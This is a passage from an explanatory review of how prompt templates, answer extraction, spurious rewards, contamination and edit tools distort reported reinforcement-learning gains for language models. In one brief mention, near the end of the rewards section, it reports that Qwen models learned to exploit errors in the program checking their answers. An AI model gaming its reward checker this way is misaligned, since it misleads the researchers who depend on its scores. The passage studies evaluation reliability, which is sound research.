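| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |

Both models scored highest with no template. With the Qwen template they scored 33.0% and 50.6%, close to the disputed baselines of 36.0% and 49.4%, so the template is a likely cause of the low baselines. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of about 60% from dropping the template, but this is a relative increase over the score with solved examples in the prompt, averaged over five mathematics tests. For the larger model, that average rose 14.4 points, from 23.8% with solved examples to 38.2% with no template.

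The R1 template also changes which model scores higher. The 7B model leads the 1.5B model by 7.2 points when given only the question, but trails it by 21.2 points with the R1 template. The 7B model can evidently do the mathematics, so its score of zero reflects a mismatch with the template. A researcher who trained it with that template could report a 69-point gain for restoring what it could already do when given only the question.

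Templates affected other model families differently. Liu and colleagues gave base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, in their case the R1 template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Testing all base models without a template would therefore favour Qwen, while using the R1 template for all of them would favour Llama and DeepSeek.

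### Meaningless text as a prompt

Shao and colleagues, the Spurious Rewards team, later put meaningless placeholder text in the evaluation prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The text came from `\lipsum`, a command in the typesetting system LaTeX. The model's MATH-500 score was 19.4 percentage points higher than with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also produced a higher score than the prompts from SimpleRL-Zoo and from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

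The placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, from a 49.4% baseline to 68.8%. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 69% is about two points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gain. It is also implausible that the placeholder text helped the model to reason. The new score is almost exactly the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured with no template, so the placeholder text may have helped by replacing a default prompt that lowered the score. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and the match could be a coincidence.

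Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training data. According to Qwen's developers, pretraining for Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. If the developers joined each question q directly to its answer o and trained on the combined text, they maximised

log P(q, o) = log P(q) + log P(o | q).

The second term rewards the model for producing an answer immediately after a question. A bare question would then match the format the model was trained on, and a template would disrupt that format. Although called a base model, it would already have had much of the training in answering questions that chat models get later.

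The experiments fit this account but don't prove it, because they tested the model's behaviour and didn't examine its training data. The account also doesn't yet explain why a page of irrelevant text does no harm. Alternatively, the model may have seen some test questions in training and recalled them more easily in their original form. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found signs of such leaks in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-14B-Base. The placeholder result covers only one model, so by itself it shows that Qwen's default prompt is a poor way to test that model, not that the prompt gives rival models an advantage.

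### Seven papers with low baselines

In their May 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with figures from Qwen's own releases or from standardized tests such as Hochlehnert and colleagues'. In most of the papers, the baseline was well below those figures. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

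Two of the papers, by Shao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, have MATH-500 baselines 14.9 and 15.7 points below those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. The official Qwen score for the 7B model, 55.4% with four solved examples, is less useful here because it is for the full MATH test and can't be compared directly with a MATH-500 score.

A second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected faults in the other papers:

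- In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the untrained model didn't follow the answer format for GSM8K. When it could put its answer in a box, it scored higher than the trained model.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested the untrained model without solved examples and in an unsuitable format. The official score with solved examples was at least as high as the score after training.
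- The VeriFree paper used a temperature of zero, which Qwen's documentation for its Qwen3 models advises against.
- A paper on entropy minimization, which trains a model to be more certain of its words, also used a very low temperature.
- In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the baseline was much lower than in other tests, but the cause is unclear.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that these diagnoses are partly guesswork. For example, they attribute the low baseline in the one-example paper to a temperature of 0.1, but Wang and colleagues report a temperature of zero on MATH-500 and used Qwen's official evaluation code. Researchers can evidently get a low baseline while following the developer's own instructions.

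Chandak and colleagues also note that some of their comparisons are not entirely fair, because they give solved examples to the untrained model but not to the trained one. They argue that adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, so training that is said to improve reasoning should at least do better. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether the training was worth the effort, but a weaker test of whether it changed the model, because the trained model might also have done better with examples.

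The essay includes no new runs of the trained models, so it shows only that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their gains, which may still be real. The Spurious Rewards team has since linked to its trained models, so others can run the missing tests.

Responding to criticism, Shao and colleagues conceded that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score is very sensitive to the prompt, but wrote that their results hold across several prompts. Their central claim was that Qwen models improve even with random or incorrect rewards, while other families mostly don't. A low starting score makes that claim less surprising but doesn't refute it. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, they state that large gains on Qwen from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

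Wang and colleagues revised their paper to say that a large part of the improvement comes from fixing the format of the model's answers, and that this is also true of training on a full dataset. They treat their main example, a problem about wind pressure on a sail, as an exception. The untrained model could nearly solve this problem already. In 128 attempts, it gave 12.7, the correct value to one decimal place, 57.8% of the time. The reward used a slightly wrong reference answer, 12.8. Training on this one problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, but it might have strengthened useful habits that the model already had.

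### Testing everything in one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. They ran nine models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters on mathematics tests, including AIME'24 and AMC'23. These two tests come from American competitions and have only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer changes a score by about three percentage points.

| What changed | Effect on the score |
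|---|---|
| Random seed (the starting point for chance choices) | Up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p (how many unlikely words the model may choose from) | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation software | No change for one model, 4.5 points for another on AIME'24 |

Hardware can affect scores because small differences in calculation may change one word and therefore the rest of the solution. Random seeds mostly add noise, and over enough runs they should favour neither the trained nor the untrained model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests.

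Temperature, token limits and prompts can favour one model, and adding more runs does not remove that advantage. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, instruction-trained models did worse without their chat templates, whereas in Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen base models did better without one. The choice of evaluation software also seems to affect models differently, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covered only two models with three runs each, and 4.5 points is only four answers out of 90.

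Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested many published models in one setup. Reinforcement learning still improved the scores of Qwen base models on MATH-500 and two other large tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, raised the MATH-500 score from 64.6% to 83.9% and the AIME'25 score from zero to 15.7%. The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, but on the newer AIME'25 they scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% before training.

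Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on MATH-500, more than any of those three. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction training remains better than most reinforcement learning of this kind. On AIME'24, however, Alibaba's version scored only 15.7%, below all three.

Gains were less reliable for models that started from a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. DeepScaleR improved clearly, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME'24, but the Open-RS models showed no significant gain. The problem with Open-RS was a high published score after training rather than a low baseline. Open-RS3's published AIME'24 score was 46.7%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, and Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%, averaged over 32 runs.

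Such a large discrepancy is not typical. Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores for trained models with their own standardized results. Eight of the published scores were higher and six were lower, and several differed by less than two points. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it can't show whether the published gains from training were accurate.

### Learning to reason or learning the format

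Training can raise a score because the model gets more answers right, or because it puts the same answers where the harness can extract them. Only the first is an improvement in reasoning. Shao and colleagues found an early clue when they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any reply with a boxed answer, right or wrong. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers. But the gain disappeared when replies containing Python code earned no reward, so the training must have changed more than the position of the answer.

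Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separates the two effects by marking the same stored replies twice. One answer reader comes from public evaluation code and often looks first in the box. The other applies the same rules to both versions of the model and accepts an explicitly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. Nothing needs to be retrained or even run again. If A is accuracy, h is the public reader and f is the fixed one, then

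format gain = [A(after, h) − A(before, h)] − [A(after, f) − A(before, f)].

This is the kind of interaction described in the first section, but with two versions of a model instead of two models, and two answer readers instead of two harnesses.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer to a question about average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, it gave the same answer in a box. A grader that accepts only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right. The following table shows how much training appeared to help on 500 ARC-Challenge science questions when different graders scored the same responses.

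| Where the reader looks | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 |
| In the box or at an explicit answer in the text (Lyu's fixed reader) | +9.8 |
| In the box, then for a letter in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's reader) | +1.0 |
| At a line beginning "Answer:" (simple-evals' reader) | −1.8 |

With the box-only reader, 20.8 points of the apparent 30.6-point gain, or 68%, came from format. Lyu says even the remaining 9.8 points is too high, because the fixed reader missed some of the untrained model's answers that Qwen2.5-Math's reader found.

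Lyu repeated the analysis on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics with four pairs of 7B models, each pair a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public readers and 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the gain came from format. Because this result could have depended on the rules Lyu wrote for the fixed reader, language models also read a sample of the replies without seeing the correct answers, which gave a share of 77%. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, so telling the untrained model which format to use doesn't solve the problem.

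These percentages don't apply to published gains in general. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which answer extractors to use on which tests, and nearly all of the format gain came from extractors that check `\boxed{}` first.

Misplaced answers don't explain the low MATH-500 baselines either, at least in Lyu's setup. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the replies with a readable answer had it in a box, both before and after training, and box-only readers measured almost no format gain. An unsuitable template can also make a model reason badly or stop before it reaches an answer, and a second reader can't recover an answer the model never wrote. To detect that, testers have to rerun both the untrained and trained models with several prompts, including the one that suits the untrained model best.

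Other 2026 follow-ups that Lyu describes support the general concern. Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened formatting features inside the model, and that accuracy rose much more under strict marking than under lenient marking. In training runs by Chang and colleagues, most of the mathematics gain under strict marking came from strict scores catching up with lenient ones. This seems to conflict with Lyu's result on MATH-500, but the models, prompts and markers differed.

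Wang and Heckel went further and gave every model, including the base models, some reinforcement learning on the test's format and type of task. The gap between models such as SimpleRL-Zoo and their base models then largely disappeared. This control lets each model adapt to the test, but it also changes the models, so it can't show what the base models could do before the extra training.

The effect was almost absent in the one larger pair that Lyu could analyse, Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with a different method, DAPO. Format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain (95% interval: −18.5% to 19.9%). The untrained 32B model already used the box when asked, and the trained model rarely used it without being asked. One pair isn't enough to tell whether model size, training method or base model made the difference.

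## Rewards that worked only because of the model's habits

A reward, like a template, can suit one model's existing habits better than another's. In an extreme case, Shao and colleagues' Spurious Rewards experiments, even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points.

### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public set of math problems. Between runs they changed only the rule that decided whether a reply earned a reward of 1 or 0.

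| Reward | Which replies earned 1 | MATH-500 gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the most common of the untrained model's 64 answers | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Each reply with a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the answer box | +13.8 |

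The February 2026 version of the paper's abstract gives the same gains for random and correct rewards. All five gains are measured from the disputed 49.4% baseline, so the dispute affects their size but not their order.

For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest this could help for two reasons. A wrong answer is often close to the right one, so much of the reasoning behind it may be sound. The model also gets no reward unless its answer is readable, so the reward partly works like a format reward.

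The random reward has no such connection to good work. It also raised the score when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, although the speed of learning varied. When the chance was zero, every reply got the same reward and the model didn't change.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and improved only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%, gained about seven points with informative rewards, and scored lower with the rest.

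Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found a similar contrast between the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the same Llama model.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.8% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 32.5% | Difference between the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +30.2 | +6.1 | 24.1 |
| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 | 22.4 |
| Incorrect | +16.2 | −6.1 | 22.3 |
| Format | +14.5 | −1.0 | 15.5 |

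Even correct rewards helped Qwen far more than Llama, but a researcher testing them on either model would conclude that they work. With random rewards, the conclusion would depend on the model. Llama lost 5.7 points with random rewards, but that is only about two standard errors on a 500-question test, so the harm to Llama is less certain than the benefit to Qwen.

### How a coin toss can push in one direction

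Shao and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training with automatically checked rewards. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is called the advantage. If four of the 16 answers earn a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The four rewarded answers have an advantage of about +1.73, and the other twelve have about −0.58. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

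Under random rewards, the expected advantage of every answer is zero, so the upward and downward pushes should cancel out. If the model is usually right, most of the rewarded answers will be correct, but so will most of the unrewarded ones, so the model's accuracy can't explain the gain.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. GRPO updates the model several times with the same batch of answers (eight times in their main setup), so the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. Clipping limits how far it can move. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO maximises

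min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit, and ε is 0.2. A positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it has fallen by more than 20%.

| Probability when the model wrote the answer | Lower limit (× 0.8) | Upper limit (× 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
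| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1. The clip therefore restrains only decreases in this token's probability. If the probability falls below 0.68, negative advantages stop acting on it while positive ones still push it up, so the average push is upward.

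The token that starts at a probability of 0.02 can cross either limit, 0.016 or 0.024. If its probability rises above 0.024, only negative advantages still affect it, and they lower it again. Over many batches, even if the reward doesn't favour a particular answer, tokens that were already very likely should become likelier, while unlikely ones have little room to grow.

To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted the rule from the code in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced a single update, which leaves nothing to clip. The average token probability and the score both rose with clipping, but there was no reliable improvement without it. The runs with the rule deleted varied greatly, and some reached high scores by chance.

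Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that training with random rewards left the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged under RLoo and REBEL, two methods without such biases. The researchers attribute the unexpected changes under GRPO and the related PPO to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation.

### Writing code that nobody runs

Strengthening a model's existing habits raises its score only if those habits are good ones. Shao and colleagues identified a good one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often solved mathematics problems by writing Python code. They call this code reasoning. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote the output it expected. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, followed it with the output 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct exact answer, 3√13.

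Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 replies contained code. These replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for replies in ordinary language. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of replies with code to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

A rough calculation shows how much the switch to code could contribute. If each style had kept its original accuracy, the score after training would have been

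0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%

This is about 10 points above the baseline, or roughly half the gain from random rewards. The calculation also assumes that code would help equally on the questions the model previously answered in words, which may be wrong.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the habit directly. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its reply with "Let's solve this using Python."

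| Model | Change (points) | Ordinary prompt (%) | Forced to start with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the improvement it got from 300 steps of training with random rewards, but made Llama much worse. Training with a reward for any reply that contained the word "python" had a similar effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its replies after 20 steps, and only the Qwen2.5-Math models improved clearly.

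The link between clipping and code is less certain. The worked example uses a token with a probability of 0.85, and the upper limit is out of reach only for tokens with probabilities above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the model chose code with a probability of 0.65 on every question, the limit would be 0.78, which it can reach. Because 0.65 is an average, code may have been almost certain from the start on many questions, but most of the improvement came from other questions. Averaged over the rewards that changed the model's strategy, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

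Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its replies but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without it, so strengthening this habit should lower its score. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues report clear gains from every reward except the random one, and nearly all of the improvement came from questions on which the model stopped using code. But *Mirage or Method?* found a 16.7-point gain from random rewards on the same model, using different prompts and a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit. That gain must have come from something other than a stronger preference for code.

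Even correct rewards can strengthen the wrong habit. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of data, then applied reinforcement learning. Its 150-million-parameter models most often ended up using the format of TinyGSM, a dataset of solutions written as code. One model with a billion parameters ended up using ordinary language, even though its code-style solutions were more accurate at the start.

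### Remembering the test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. MATH-500 was public long before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, and the training data may have included its questions and solutions, a problem called contamination. If so, random rewards would help the model recall those solutions but teach it nothing about solving problems.

The test was to show a model only the beginning of a question and let it continue. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and solved it, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors. The following table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly.

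| Test | Part shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | First 40% | 39.2 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | First 60% | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | First 60% | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | First 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | First 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given only 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer on 41.2% of MATH-500. The drop to zero on the two newest tests makes it very hard to explain the results on older tests as lucky guesses about how questions usually continue.

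Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each kind for validation. The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 that fell as the error grew. With this reward, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at best marginal gains, which faded as problems went from five steps to ten, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

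They also argue that most of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only makes up for the low starting score under the chat template. Training with random rewards raised the model's score to 70.8%, close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured without a template or any training, while correct rewards raised it clearly higher.

### Telling a habit from a memory

Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument and use the same 0.85 example, but they think the very likely tokens on MATH-500 belong to remembered answers. On the ten-step calculations, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, with clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping had little to strengthen. Both groups agree that random rewards bring out something the model learned earlier, but they disagree about whether it was a method or the answers.

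Qwen's performance could reflect both leaked solutions and a habit of using code. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen partial questions, some of its correct replies contained valid Python, so the model may have learned to use code partly from leaked solutions. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of stored answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories, so the habit seems tied to familiar wording.

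Separating the explanations would require new problems that resemble MATH-500 in subject and difficulty, and on which writing code helps the model just as much. If random rewards also raised the score on these problems, remembered questions couldn't be the cause. If the model used more code on both sets but improved only on MATH-500, contamination would be the better explanation.

RandomCalculation only partly meets this requirement. Its problems are new, but they are also a different kind of task, and code that isn't run may not help much with long decimals. We would expect the lack of a gain under either explanation.

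AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, because its questions are competition problems written after the training data was collected. Rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards had added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. The difference favours contamination as the explanation, but each test has only 30 questions, and the newer one may have been too hard for a change of method to help.

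Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. During this training, the model's probability for the correct MATH-500 answers rose, while its probability for the full text, including the question, fell. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked whether the correct answers returned. In Qwen, this recovery stayed strong up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. The team could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated tests by scaling the activity of particular neurons in these layers.

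This is good evidence that particular layers help produce the new correct answers, but weaker evidence that those answers were memorised. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had newly learned to solve with code. On LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean comparison, spurious rewards produced a small gain, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this to better formatting and existing ability, so their explanation allows for some effect without memorisation.

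### Gains without leaked questions

Other experiments found improvements where contamination is unlikely. *Mirage or Method?* proposes that spurious rewards work when the model is already good at the task, measured by whether at least one of several attempts is correct. Its best example is the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test with newly defined rules. Given the beginning of each question, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce the rest of any of them. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

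The results on the Counterfactual part of the same test are less convincing. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 13.6 points, but incorrect rewards lowered it by 4.4, and Llama's score barely changed from its starting 86.4%. On harder logic tasks, neither model benefited reliably from random or incorrect rewards, while correct rewards still produced large gains. On SynLogic, a set of generated puzzles, correct rewards raised Llama's score from 0.8% to 21.0%, and random rewards lowered it to zero.

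Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also stress the model's strength and reject clipping as the cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This difference in size doesn't rule out clipping, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while a small correction that always acts in the same direction can accumulate. Their training runs are stronger evidence, because scores often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues' explanation predicts.

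Chen and colleagues also found that random rewards improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. They report a comparable gain with clipping. These gains don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both the original Llama and its teacher had seen MATH-500.

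To explain why stronger models benefit, they calculate how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. If c of G answers are correct, the expected loss is

c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either two or 14 are, so the formula alone doesn't favour strong models. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model loses more from correct answers that go unrewarded than from wrong answers that earn a reward. But in every case, the expected loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given. The calculation helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why their scores rise.

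*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used more selective, task-focused data. The test consisted of synthetic arithmetic problems, so leaked questions can't be the full explanation.

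| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Start (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward can't fully explain the difference. Part of it comes from what the model had learned before. The result also qualifies the finding that OLMo models don't respond to random rewards, since two versions of one model responded differently.

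One run reached 80.0%, but the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points, so random rewards did not reliably improve the model. Picking the best run afterwards also requires the correct answers, even if training didn't use them.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised a later OLMo-2 version's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no score rose above 23%. Some of the gain may come from learning to put the answer on the requested line. But a model can't recall the answer to a question it never received, so this experiment is the clearest evidence that random rewards can strengthen a general habit.

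Contamination probably accounts for much of the unusually large gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can work without it. The role of clipping remains unsettled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, also describes the debate as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Testing a reward on several families

Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be measuring what that model already does well. In Shao and colleagues' setup, assigning rewards at random raised the model's score by slightly more than 20 points, so a 20-point gain from a new reward could be less impressive than it looks.

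They tried two published training methods on ten models to see whether this had already happened. One method trains on a single example, and the other rewards the model for matching its own most common answer to each test question. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but rarely helped the others.

A small change to a reward can reverse which model it helps. The format reward helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but harmed OLMo2-7B-SFT, an OLMo model with additional instruction training. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its replies, but those replies were right only 21.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for its replies in ordinary language. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to replies without Python, Qwen's gain disappeared and the OLMo model improved by 8.9 points. Neither version of the reward checked whether an answer was right, and each helped the model whose habits it happened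 to correct or strengthen.

Flaws in a reward can also affect some model families more than others. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen models learned to exploit errors in the program that checked their answers, while Llama-3.1-8B did not, even after researchers primed it to.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such a control. Its developers trained with random rewards to check for contamination and found no gain on any benchmark. Given Mao and colleagues' results on synthetic problems, a gain would not have proved that test questions had leaked. It would still have shown that a better score after training was not enough evidence that the real reward worked.

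## Coding agents: edit tools, resource limits and whole harnesses

A coding agent searches the files of an existing software project, edits some of them and runs tests, often over dozens of steps. The file-editing tool is one of the easiest parts of its harness to study, because a researcher can replace it without changing anything else.

### One correction in three formats

Suppose a function should return the number of items in a list but returns one too few:

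```
function count(items) {
  return items.length - 1;
}
```

With search and replace, the model writes the old text and the new text:

```
old:   return items.length - 1;
new:   return items.length;
```

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses an edit format in which the model writes the old text and the new text, and the harness finds the old text in the file and replaces it. The model has to copy the old text exactly, including spaces and indentation, and the harness rejects the edit if that text occurs more than once.

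A patch describes the same change as a marked-up piece of the file:

```
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 function count(items) {
-  return items.length - 1;
+  return items.length;
 }
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign a line to add, and a space a line to keep. The numbers at the top mean that the piece starts at line 1 and is three lines long, both before and after the change. OpenAI's Codex agent uses its own variant of this format, called apply_patch.

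With line identifiers, the harness adds a short tag to each line when it shows the file to the model:

```
1:a3|function count(items) {
2:f1|  return items.length - 1;
3:0e|}
```

The model then issues a command to replace line 2:f1 and writes only the new line. The harness computes the tag, f1, from the line's content. If the line has changed since the model read it, the tag should no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

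A model trained mostly on search and replace may correctly identify the faulty line and still write a patch with a miscounted header or a missing space. The harness can't apply the patch, so the benchmark records a failure to fix the bug. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models struggle to produce exact line numbers even when the code they receive is numbered. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), which tests how well models handle diff formats, tried replacing the plus and minus signs with the arguably clearer words ADD and DEL. This version performed poorly in most settings, perhaps because models have seen so many patches with the usual signs.

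A failed edit wastes a step and can also harm later ones. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that errors stay in the model's context, use up tokens and make its later decisions worse.

### The edit-tool experiment

The security researcher Can Bölük (2026) compared the three formats in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, although the text of the post refers to sixteen models. Bölük took random files from React, a library for building web pages, and planted one small bug in each, such as a swapped operator or a deleted check. The model received tools for reading, editing and writing files, and a plain description of the bug that named the file and usually the function. A fix counted as correct if the file matched the original after formatting. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times with each edit tool.

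Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 gained the most, solving 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with line identifiers. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer tokens with line identifiers because it didn't have to keep retrying.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with line identifiers, 5.0 points above what Bölük calls Google's best attempt. That is the smallest gain for which Bölük gives a figure. Line identifiers matched or beat search and replace for most of the sixteen models, which means that a few did better with search and replace and no single tool would have suited them all.

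With 540 attempts per model and tool, each score has a standard error of about two points. Grok's 61.6-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's 5.0-point gain is only about twice the standard error of the difference. The gains also have different baselines, since Grok's is measured from its score with patches.

The experiment makes the edit tool look more important than it would be in ordinary work. Because the description identifies the bug and its location, making the edit is most of the task. On a harder task, a model that can't find the bug will fail with any tool. The scoring also counts a correct fix as a failure if it differs from the original code. Bölük invented the line identifiers and maintains the harness.

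The results suggest that a format can suit a model because it is easy to use, not only because the model trained on it. Line identifiers were new to all the models, yet most did at least as well with them as with search and replace. Line identifiers are easier to use because the model doesn't have to copy old text or count lines.

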